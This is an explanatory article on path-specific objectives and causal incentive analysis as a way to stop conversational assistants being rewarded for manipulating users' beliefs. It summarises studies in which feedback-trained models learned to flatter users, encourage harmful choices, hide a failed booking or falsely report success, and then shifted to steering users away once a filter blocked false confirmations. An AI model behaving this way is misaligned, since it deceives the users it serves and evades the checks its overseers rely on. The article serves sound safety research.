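# Path-specific objectives for conversational language-model assistants

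## Conversation, feedback and causal diagrams

A path-specific objective is a training target that counts only the effects of an artificial agent's actions that reach the reward through causal paths its designers approve. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) for situations where an agent could earn more reward by influencing something it should leave alone, such as a person's preferences. They tested it on a toy game and a simulated content recommender.

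An assistant is a language model that converses with users and is trained further after its initial training on text. Some of this further training uses ratings from users. A reply can earn a good rating because it was right, because it pleased the user, or because the user has not yet found out what was wrong with it.

### Training on ratings

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company produces new versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model pre-trained on a large body of text, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal replies, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score each reply, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users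 like the reply. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves after training.

Human judgments in this loop have mostly come from paid raters. In September 2025, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still described assistants as trained mainly on fixed collections of such annotations. The other source is user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the person in the conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this feedback appeals to providers because it is free, tracks the satisfaction that their business depends on, and lets a model adapt to individual tastes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, using an additional reward signal built from thumbs data, and withdrew the update within days because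 it flattered users. The company thinks the new signal was one of several changes that may have contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

In its simplest form, the procedure is a loop, which Williams and colleagues ran with simulated users. The developer collects conversations with the current model, trains on those with especially good or bad ratings, replaces the old model with the new one, and repeats. Users give a thumbs up or down to one reply at a time, whereas paid raters usually choose between two replies to the same prompt, so the loop uses a training method designed for single labels. Users' messages can also serve as feedback. Jin and colleagues classified user messages from a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations and found that 26.5 percent tried a request again with some correction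 or comment, while 1.25 percent were praise. In one of their methods, a language model summarizes a user's past conversations in a profile, a reward model scores 64 candidate replies using that profile, and the best and worst become a training example.

An assistant usually has less information about paid raters than about users. As Williams and colleagues point out, the prompt normally contains no information about the rater who will score the response, so training can reinforce only tricks that work on raters on average. (Raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception.) A user's own messages may show that he is lonely, a committed partisan, or inclined to defer, and an assistant with a memory of earlier conversations has more information about him.

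Many assistants can operate other software, and the user may never see what they did with it. In one of the settings that Williams and colleagues built, the user asks for a booking, the booking tool returns an error, and the user sees neither the attempt nor the error. If the assistant then reports success, the user rating the reply cannot tell that the booking failed. Paid raters miss things too, so users differ from them only in degree. Users also rate early, and may give a thumbs-up to advice to quit a job long before anyone knows how the decision turned out.

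Paid raters, like users, may reward agreement over truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that raters may favour a reply that endorses the stance in the prompt because it feels supportive or face-saving, even when they do not share the belief. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three collections of human judgments. They took how often the preferred reply agreed more with the user than its rival did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The margin was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers asked to judge as if they had written the requests, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' replies, and 1.5 in a collection from annotators in five countries. Overall, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the Chatbot Arena users did. But for moral and interpersonal claims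 that a language-model grader marked as invalid, where agreement does the most damage, the margin was 23.4 points among the users, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and minus 2.3 among the international annotators. Because the grading was automated and the three collections contain different conversations, the difference between voters may explain only some of this large gap.

### One exchange as a causal diagram

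A causal influence diagram is a graph of causal arrows, without loops, whose nodes represent an agent's decisions, its rewards and other facts about the world. An arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal version on which path-specific objectives are based.

A single exchange with an assistant needs four nodes: what the user has said, the reply (the decision), the user's state of mind after reading it, and the rating (the reward). What the user has said affects all the rest. The assistant reads it, it reflects what the user already thought, and the same reply may suit one request and miss another. From the reply, two routes lead to the rating:

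- reply → rating
- reply → state of mind → rating

The direct route from reply to rating is an idealisation, because users read a reply before rating it, and reading changes their state of mind a little. The arrow represents qualities that would affect the rating regardless of how the reply changed the user's convictions or mood, such as whether code runs or a translation is suitable. Whoever draws the diagram decides which effects count as direct and which pass through the user's state of mind, and much of the later difficulty comes from that decision.

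An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when influencing that variable is a way to get more reward. The formal definition by Everitt and colleagues uses a hypothetical. Let U be the total reward when the agent acts optimally. Let U(X_d) be the reward if the variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else followed from the decision actually taken. There is an incentive over X if, for every optimal way of acting,

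E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

In an example with invented numbers, a user shows the assistant a weak business plan. A candid reply adds 0.5 to the rating through its usefulness and 0.1 through the user's mood, for a total of 0.6. A reply full of praise adds 0.3 through its usefulness and 0.5 through the user's mood, for a total of 0.8, so training on the rating favours praise. If the assistant gave the same praise but the user's mood were what the candid reply would have produced, the rating would drop to 0.3 plus 0.1, or 0.4. Because changing only the mood changes the rating, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive over the user's mood.

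One can often find such incentives without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. The path is necessary because without it, either the decision cannot affect X or changing X cannot affect the reward. They also showed how to construct, for any diagram with such a path, a case where the incentive exists. The theorem applies to longer conversations if one fixes in advance how the assistant will behave in later turns.

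The user's state of mind lies on such a path, so the diagram allows the incentive. The user's earlier messages do not lie on one, because the reply cannot change them. In a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues apply the same test to human feedback in general. They write that people have to observe a system's behaviour before they can evaluate it, and that the system can get better feedback by influencing them. They add that the incentive exists even when the interaction lasts a single step. Rewarding each reply only for its own score therefore does not remove the incentive.

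Everitt and colleagues describe the test's limits. It identifies possible incentives but does not measure their strength, and it depends on the diagram's arrows being correct. It also does not address side effects, since an agent with no incentive to influence a variable may still change it substantially.

### Delicate state

An instrumental control incentive is not bad in itself. Whether the user's program runs also lies on the causal path from the reply to the rating, and users want the assistant to influence that. Farquhar and colleagues are concerned only about what they call delicate state, a part of the environment that is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

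"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" uses a person's political beliefs as its example of a delicate state, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. No company could properly rank its users' political beliefs and train towards the top of the ranking, and even designers who thought a ranking possible might not trust themselves to state it. Political beliefs are also open to manipulation, since someone with no scruples about the means has many ways to shift another person's politics. Leaving politics out of the reward function does not remove the incentive to shift users' views if users whose views have hardened give better ratings.

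Farquhar and colleagues also count a state as subtle when a designer can specify the right reward but cannot enforce it, as when an agent can alter the mechanism that computes its reward. The failed booking fits this case. Clearly, the user should believe that the booking failed. But the user's belief is part of the mechanism that produces the rating, and a false belief leads to a better rating.

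The proposal needs one more property, stability, meaning that influence nobody aimed at the state is unlikely to harm it.

### Informing, persuading, flattering, deceiving

All four act on the user's state of mind and have the same arrows in the diagram, so the differences between them have to come from definitions.

Informing users means giving them true and relevant content and affecting their beliefs only through that content. Persuasion is broader. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the word for any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which has open aims and offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. A doctor who presents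 the evidence for a vaccine in the hope that the patient will take it both informs and persuades.

People mostly agree on the clear cases at either end but not on where the line between them falls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction contentious in practice, and philosophers have not settled it either. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, meaning getting people to violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper holds that counterexamples had already seriously undermined rival accounts based on hidden influence, subverted autonomy or bypassed reason, and argues that the trickery account fails too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists continual nagging, which is neither hidden nor false, among manipulative tactics.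 Ward and colleagues use a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, which would exclude nagging.

Flattery, or sycophancy, is telling users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It need not involve a false statement. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), which draws on research into human communication, treats flattery as related to deception but distinct from it, since a speaker can often flatter by exaggerating or by selectively leaving out faults. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise does not require a factual error, but it does require a cue from the user that invites alignment, a reply that moves towards the cue, and a resulting loss of independent judgment or due correction. Neither warmth nor agreement is enough on its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accordingly count agreement only where the context calls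 for correction, qualification or resistance. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues found five different ways of measuring sycophancy in use, and no work that checked them against what people perceive as sycophantic.

Akbulut and colleagues define deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. It is open to argument whether deception also includes keeping someone from a true belief, a question covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of definitions (2008). For example, an assistant that asks about seat preferences without mentioning the failed booking has stated nothing false. "Deliberately" is also open to argument, since it is a strange word to apply to a trained model. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a causal reading that makes no claim about inner life: an agent intends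 an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. Farquhar and colleagues similarly treat influence on a state as intentional wherever the agent has an incentive to influence that state. On such a reading, a training method that removes the incentive also removes the intent, and so removes manipulation and deception as defined here, though the user might still end up misinformed.

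Ordinary training on user feedback rewards the combined effect of the two routes from reply to rating. Everitt and colleagues sketched a way to count some routes and ignore others when training a content recommender. They proposed rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing those preferences. A path-specific objective generalises this idea by scoring the reply as if the user were in the state of mind that some default reply would have produced. This is awkward for an assistant, because informing people also works by changing what they think.

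## What assistants learn when user ratings are the reward

Williams and colleagues ran their loop of rating and retraining in four settings to find out what a language model learns when user ratings are the reward.

### Four settings with simulated users

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to avoid harmful replies. Two of the settings consist of a single reply. In therapy talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger and expresses a strong wish to give in to it. In political questions, a user asks about a contested topic in words that reveal a liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right outlook. The other two settings have two turns each. In booking help, the hidden booking error occurs every time. In action advice, an undecided user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and then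 makes a choice.

A second model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues averaged the ratings over each conversation, labelled the top sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs down, and trained on those. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used ratings because models asked directly for a thumbs up or down followed the instruction badly and gave feedback too often. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote enough opening situations that the assistant never saw the same one twice in training, so it could not succeed by memorising replies.

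For action advice, another model estimated from the conversation how likely the user was to do the harmful thing, and the simulation drew the user's decision at random with that probability. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The simulation therefore explicitly includes an indirect route from reply to rating, in which the reply affects the decision and the decision affects the rating.

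| Setting | Topics | Opening situations | Turns | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | 1 | Encouraging the harmful wish |
| Booking help | 4 | 12,800 | 2 | Hiding the error, steering users away from booking |
| Action advice | 8 | 25,600 | 2 | Nudging users towards the harmful choice |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | 1 | Agreeing with any view, however extreme |

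### What the models learned

Harmful replies became common within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. In booking help, the simulated user tended to give a low rating whenever the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to avoid mentioning it in one of three ways. It reported that the booking had gone through, cast doubt on the plan (for instance, by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. In action advice, it left out the drawbacks of the harmful option, and many more users chose it. In therapy talk, it stopped discussing consequences and encouraged the user instead, sometimes adding practical advice.

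Before training on user ratings, the model behaved well except in some action-advice conversations and on the political questions, where it already flattered users heavily. The training therefore caused nearly all of the false booking reports and the encouragement in therapy conversations, but it only strengthened the political flattery.

These results do not seem to depend on the particular model or training method. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, with an alternative method that trains only on the best conversations. They also tried to optimise over as many as ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the problem worse. The evidence therefore covers rewards that arrive within a turn or two, which were enough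 to teach deception.

The learned behavior carried over to topics that Williams and colleagues had held out of training, and a model trained only on action advice also falsely reported successful bookings. Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. These tests check whether a model's quiz answers shift when the user suggests an answer, whether its comments on a poem or an argument become warmer when the user claims to like the piece, and how much toxic language it produces. In their post about the experiment, Williams and colleagues report that scores rose slightly after training on therapy talk and political questions and stayed the same after training on booking help. After training on action advice, the flattery scores fell while harmful advice increased, so a developer who looked only at these tests would have concluded that the model had improved.

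Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. Williams and colleagues asked a model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, although they had never trained the model on written reasoning. When helping with bookings, a model that reasoned first stopped inventing confirmations but still did not mention the error.

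Several features of the simulation limit what it shows about people. In the main runs, every user was gameable, meaning that the assistant could use harmful means to get positive feedback from them. Williams and colleagues call this unrealistic, especially for therapy talk, where many people would value a hard truth. But they argue that a small minority is enough, since a model also learned the harmful behaviour when only 2 percent of therapy-talk users were gameable. In three of the four settings, the rater was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same model they were training, so the trained model may have learned partly to exploit the rater's habits rather than human ones. In booking help, the error message told the assistant not to suggest booking after an error, which may have made it more likely to steer the user away. Outside the simulation, harmful choices do not reliably lead to pleasant experiences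 and better ratings.

Williams and colleagues claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and do not estimate how often it would. They say that repeated deployment to real people would have been costly and, in these settings, ethically doubtful. Instead, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead paid annotators on factual and coding questions. Of the four settings, booking help depends least on what the users are like, because no user can see the failed attempt.

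### Two attempted repairs

Williams and colleagues first mixed safety data into every round of training. The data came from two public collections of comparisons between better and worse replies, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, with each comparison split into a positive and a negative example. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the training data, the harmful behaviour decreased only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in others. The safety data did improve the model's scores on the tests for flattery and toxicity. A likely explanation is that the model learned good replies to the prompts in the safety data, while the ratings went on rewarding harmful replies in the four settings. If so, adding safety data may only make the problem harder to see, because the test scores improve while the harmful behaviour remains.

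The second repair used another model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to veto training conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, even if the user had given a thumbs up. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a longer set of written principles, a harm score from 1 to 5 with a low cut-off, and a version that trained on vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best, and using the harm score and negative examples together did not give the benefits of both.

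In therapy talk and political questions, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations and left only mild ones for training, but the model still learned to produce extreme replies. In therapy talk, the share of conversations that the filter rejected eventually rose to almost 100 percent. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated. Among acceptable replies, the slightly more indulgent ones had higher ratings, and training pushed the model further in that direction than any of its examples had gone. They conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough if small steps towards harm still consistently earn higher ratings in the remaining examples. In these two settings, the filter would have been more useful for blocking replies before they reached users, since it could still catch most of the extreme ones.

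In booking help and action advice, the filter did not detect the harm. Williams and colleagues had given it the full record of the failed booking and instructions stating that hiding an error from the user was a form of deception. The filter rejected false confirmations, and the model stopped producing them. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter allowed. Users would eventually have found out about a false confirmation, but they may never realise that the assistant talked them out of a trip because the booking tool had failed. A filter blocks some ways of earning a good rating but does not change the reward for the others.

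### How optimisation amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) offers a mathematical account of why optimising for ratings can make flattery more common. It considers prompts in which the user signals a false belief, and replies that either endorse the belief or do not. Its model of training is an idealised one. Developers want high reward, but they also want the trained model to stay close to the original, and a number β sets how much weight reward has in this trade-off. The best solution changes the probability of each reply as follows:

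new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the original model's replies, which keeps the probabilities summing to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that any behaviour becomes more common under this rule exactly when it has a positive covariance with e^(β × reward) among the replies the model already gives. For agreement with a false belief, this becomes

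change in the share of agreeing replies = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the original share of agreeing replies, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among them, and m₀ is the same average among the other replies. Agreement becomes more common if m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p × (1 − p) means that training has little to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, or almost always does.

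Behaviour that is rare in the original model can still become common if training is repeated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing replies have a reward of 1, the others have 0, and β is 1. An original share of 2 percent becomes about 5 percent. If the developer then repeats the procedure from the new model with the same reward, as in the loop of rating and retraining, the share rises to 13, 29, 53 and 75 percent in the next four rounds. In this idealised setting, repeating a round has the same effect as raising β. This fits how quickly rare behaviours became common in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. But the formula treats each reply separately, so it does not describe the extrapolation from mild to extreme replies that defeated their filter.

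When β is small, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. When β is large, a few replies with exceptional rewards can determine whether agreement increases. Suppose every correction has a reward of 1, while one agreeing reply in ten has a reward of 4 and the other nine have 0. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.4, so weak optimisation makes agreement rarer. At β = 1, however, m₁ is about 6.4 and m₀ about 2.7, so agreement becomes more common. A developer could therefore find that honest replies have the higher average reward and still end up with a more flattering model.

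The reward usually comes from a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies. If the fitted model can reproduce those choices exactly, agreeing replies have the higher mean reward if and only if the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing reply is positive across pairs with one agreeing and one correcting reply. Log-odds give extra weight to near-unanimous choices, so strong objections to a few outrageous replies can outweigh a majority leaning towards agreement. For example, if raters chose the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative, and correcting replies would have the higher mean reward. A second theorem covers fitted models that reproduce choices imperfectly, for which the bias towards agreement has to exceed a bound that grows with the error.

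The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the researchers also tested the idea on publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added a false belief by having the user either suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the replies that endorsed the false belief had the higher average score. Because the researchers chose whether each reply would agree, this shows which replies the reward favours but doesn't measure how often an assistant agrees unprompted.

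To test the effect of optimisation, they had a model generate N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement than for correction, and less common on the others, which were the majority. So optimising for human preferences does not always increase flattery. Still, the model agreed with false beliefs more often overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

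That test used no user feedback, so human preferences can amplify flattery without it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures, but does not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person is more likely to hold the mistaken belief and to prefer a reply that shares it. The comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives this conjecture mixed support, since Chatbot Arena users, who judge replies to their own prompts, stood out only on invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

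Williams and colleagues note that earlier research has not settled how much of the original model's flattery comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already present in the text that models are first trained on. Their proposed remedy, a penalty on agreement during training, prevents flattery from increasing but does not reduce what the original model already had.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

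OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of flattery reaching the public after a change in how a company used ratings. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. By the company's account, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions, in ways the company had not intended. These behaviours are similar to those that emerged in therapy talk, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

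OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, on 29 April, it blamed short-term feedback and admitted that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to refine its training and the model's standing instructions, and to build more safeguards for honesty. Willison (2025) had criticised this statement as thin, but welcomed the second, on 2 May, as comparable to a good post-mortem of a system failure.

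The second explanation is that the update upset the balance between rewards. According to passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI found thumbs data often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the changes in the update, including the new thumbs signal, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. If this is right, the pressure towards flattery already existed, and the update weakened a restraint on it. Even a mostly informative new signal can then do damage, because any weight it has reduces the relative weight of the others.

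*The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that OpenAI's offline tests before release did not detect the problem, and that the company had asked its testers to look at tone and style without mentioning flattery. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of good results in A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users and compare how the users respond. User approval was thus part of both the reward and the evidence that the reward had worked. If a model has learned to please users at their expense, such a test will tend to count that as success.

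The episode is weaker evidence about cause than the simulations, because one cannot tell how much flattery the thumbs signal would have caused without the other changes in the update. Flattery is also not specific to that update. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, dated July to December 2025, months after the withdrawal. Some users still complained of automatic praise and of a model that approved every business idea. Others, especially people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought out affirming replies for emotional support. The researchers searched for posts using words related to flattery, so the collection cannot show how common flattery was, and it contains no information about how OpenAI trained the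 models. It does show that some users want affirmation, and they would presumably reward it.

### User signals in Meta's character chatbots

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of user feedback in a commercial product. It describes how Meta developed the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta produced 15 versions, the last eight of them between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025. It explicitly aimed to increase engagement, measured by how many people used the characters and how much. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the baseline, by up to 8.8 percent in the number of users and 19.4 percent in the amount of use.

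Most of the reward came from trained annotators, who ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were. Nie and colleagues also trained smaller models to predict whether real users would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, react to it with a heart, thumbs up or thumbs down, or write a comment. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs up largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. Nie and colleagues still judged the prediction models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, because a chat model could exploit several biases in them.

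- Users often do not react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs up to the final answer, so the prediction model favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the prediction model favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the purpose of the chat. Romantic role-play and image requests, for instance, have different ratios, and the prediction model can score well by recognising the purpose without judging the reply.
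- The prediction model puts too much weight on how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

The failure of the twelfth version also influenced the decision. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the A/B test, the number of people using the characters barely changed, and the amount they used them fell by 2.9 percent. The model also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that it had over-optimised the reward model, and they now aim to keep such win rates below 65 percent. This failure does not isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, because annotators' preferences over replies to user traffic also shaped the reward.

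Their solution was to use the predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs up only as additional scores when ranking candidate replies. A model generates several replies to each prompt, and the chat model is trained on the highest-ranked one if it is good enough. This limits how far training can raise the predicted ratings, but training still pushes them up. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proved that choosing the best of N replies makes traits common among the top-scoring replies more frequent. If flattery raises the predicted rating, the ranking still favours it, though other scores can outweigh this effect.

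It is also unclear how much the final models flattered users. Nie and colleagues tracked response characteristics including emojis, preachy tone, unnecessary refusals and positive sentiment, but not flattery. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45 to 60 percent between the first and last versions, which they count as an improvement. It may be one, but a measure of positive sentiment does not distinguish warm replies from flattering ones.

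One of their experiments shows that a habit can spread even when it does not affect the reward. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model imitating and exaggerating the style of earlier turns in the conversations used as prompts. Flattery in past conversations might persist in the same way, in which case correcting the reward would not be enough to remove it.

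The biases that Nie and colleagues found differ from the incentive in the causal diagram. An assistant that earns a better rating by improving the user's mood is exploiting a real effect on the user. An assistant that adds good wishes because a prediction model associates them with thumbs up is exploiting a mistake in that model, and the user's mood need not change. A path-specific objective addresses the first problem but not the second, and a developer who applies one to an assistant will probably need a prediction model too, because nobody can collect a real rating from a user in a state of mind that never occurred.

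## The path-specific objective applied to a reply

To train an assistant on a path-specific objective, the developer changes only how the score is calculated. The user still reads the actual reply, and it still affects them.

### Robust and delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which the state of the world at each step depends only on the previous state and the agent's last action. They divide that state into delicate state, Z, and robust state, S, which the agent may safely pursue. For an assistant that makes bookings, Z would contain the user's beliefs, mood and preferences, and S would contain the airline's records and any files the assistant has written.

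The user's beliefs and the robust state affect each other over time. A user who believes he has a flight books a hotel, which changes the records. A confirmation email then changes what he believes. So a shopping assistant rewarded only for completed purchases, which are robust state, can still earn more by convincing the user that he needs the product.

Deciding what to treat as delicate is partly a moral choice, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In their simulated recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate but users' loyalty, meaning how often users come back, as robust, because they see nothing wrong with building loyalty through good service. The developer of a companion chatbot might decide otherwise, since a lonely user may keep coming back for reasons that do him no good.

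### The path-specific effect

Farquhar and colleagues base their objective on the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. The total effect of an action is the difference between the outcome under that action and the outcome under a reference action. A path-specific effect is the same difference when the new action has an influence only along selected arrows of the causal diagram. Along the other arrows, everything proceeds as if the agent had taken the reference action.

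*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results partly by changing attendance. To exclude the effect through attendance, one would compare test results with and without the online lecture, holding attendance in both cases at what it would have been if the lecture were not online.

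In a path-specific objective, the reference action is the default action, written ā, and the selected arrows are the approved paths. For a candidate action a, the effect is

effect(a) = U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)

Here U(a, Z_ā) is the total reward if the agent takes action a while the delicate state has the value it would have had under ā. The subtracted term is the same for every candidate action, so it does not affect which is best, and the developer can train on U(a, Z_ā) alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains on U(a, Z_a), where the delicate state has the value a produces.

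Everitt and colleagues used the same replacement as a hypothetical to detect an instrumental control incentive. A path-specific objective makes the replacement permanent, so that changing the variable no longer changes the score. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues imagine an agent with two copies of its decision, the first affecting the world only through the variable in question and the second affecting it in every other way. When that variable is the delicate state, a path-specific objective fixes the first copy at the default action and trains only the second.

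### Proposition 1

Farquhar and colleagues' Proposition 1 applies to any process that divides into robust and delicate state in this way. They prove that an agent optimal for the path-specific objective has no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state, and that the effect along the approved paths equals U(a, Z_ā) up to a constant that does not depend on the action.

The proof starts from the full diagram of the process and deletes every arrow into the delicate state from the agent's current or later actions, or from the robust state at the same or later steps. The proof must also delete the arrows from the robust state because an action could otherwise change the robust state at one step and, through it, the delicate state at the next. After these deletions, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, so none leads through it to a reward. A theorem on directed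 paths that Everitt and colleagues had already proved then implies that the reduced diagram allows no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state.

Under Pearl's definition, a deleted arrow carries the value it would have carried under the default action. Since every route into the delicate state starts from that default, the delicate state takes its default value, Z_ā, wherever the reward or the robust state depends on it. The effect along the approved paths is then the ordinary total reward with Z_ā substituted for Z, minus the reward of the default action.

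An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is also optimal for ordinary reward in the reduced environment. Its incentives are therefore those the reduced diagram allows, even though the real environment still contains the deleted arrows.

The proposition assumes that the diagram is correct and that the agent is trained to the optimum. A language model already has habits when this stage of training begins, and changing the score removes a habit only if the habit now scores worse than the alternatives. Williams and colleagues found heavy political flattery in their model before any training on user ratings. A path-specific objective would not reward that flattery for pleasing the user, but the flattery might persist if no other part of the reward penalized it.

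### The steps for one reply

For a single exchange, the delicate state is the user's state of mind after reading the reply. To train an assistant this way, a developer would have to do the following.

1. Draw the causal diagram and decide which parts of it are delicate. For an assistant, this means deciding which beliefs, moods and preferences the training should not reward the assistant for changing.
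2. Delete, for the purpose of scoring, every arrow through which the reply reaches the delicate state. This includes indirect routes, such as a calendar entry that the assistant writes and the user reads later.
3. Choose a default reply.
4. Estimate the state of mind that the user would have had after the default reply. The user in that state is the counterfactual user.
5. Calculate the reward that the actual reply would earn if the user were in that state of mind, including any reward that does not depend on the user at all.
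6. Update the model so that replies with high scores become more likely.

The estimate in step 4 must not depend on the actual reply, even indirectly. If it did, the assistant could raise its score by changing the estimate, and the incentive would return. In the extreme case, the developer uses the state of mind that the actual reply produced, and the procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning.

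Steps 3 and 4 are the difficult ones because the default determines what counts as an effect and, outside a simulation, nobody can observe how the user would have reacted to a reply he never received. Farquhar and colleagues note that even the user's actual beliefs may be hard to observe.

In a longer conversation, a reply also affects later turns. Their definition therefore has the developer assume that the assistant will follow a fixed policy in all later turns, the one it currently expects to follow. The score then counts rewards from the whole conversation but holds the user's state of mind at each later turn to what it would have been if the assistant had started with the default reply. A reply that wins the user's trust in order to exploit it three turns later would get no reward for the trust.

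### A failed booking

This example of the calculation uses invented numbers and a failed flight booking that the user cannot see, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. The reward is the sum of two parts. For the first, a program compares the reply with the tool's record, without involving the user, and awards up to 0.4. The second is the user's rating, which depends only on what he believes about his trip after reading the reply.

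The assistant can admit the error, claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip. The default is a neutral reply, such as an acknowledgement of the request, after which the user would give a rating of 0.2.

| Reply | Check against the record | Rating, actual belief | Ordinary score | Rating, default belief | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the error | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
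| Claim success | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Talk the user out of the trip | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

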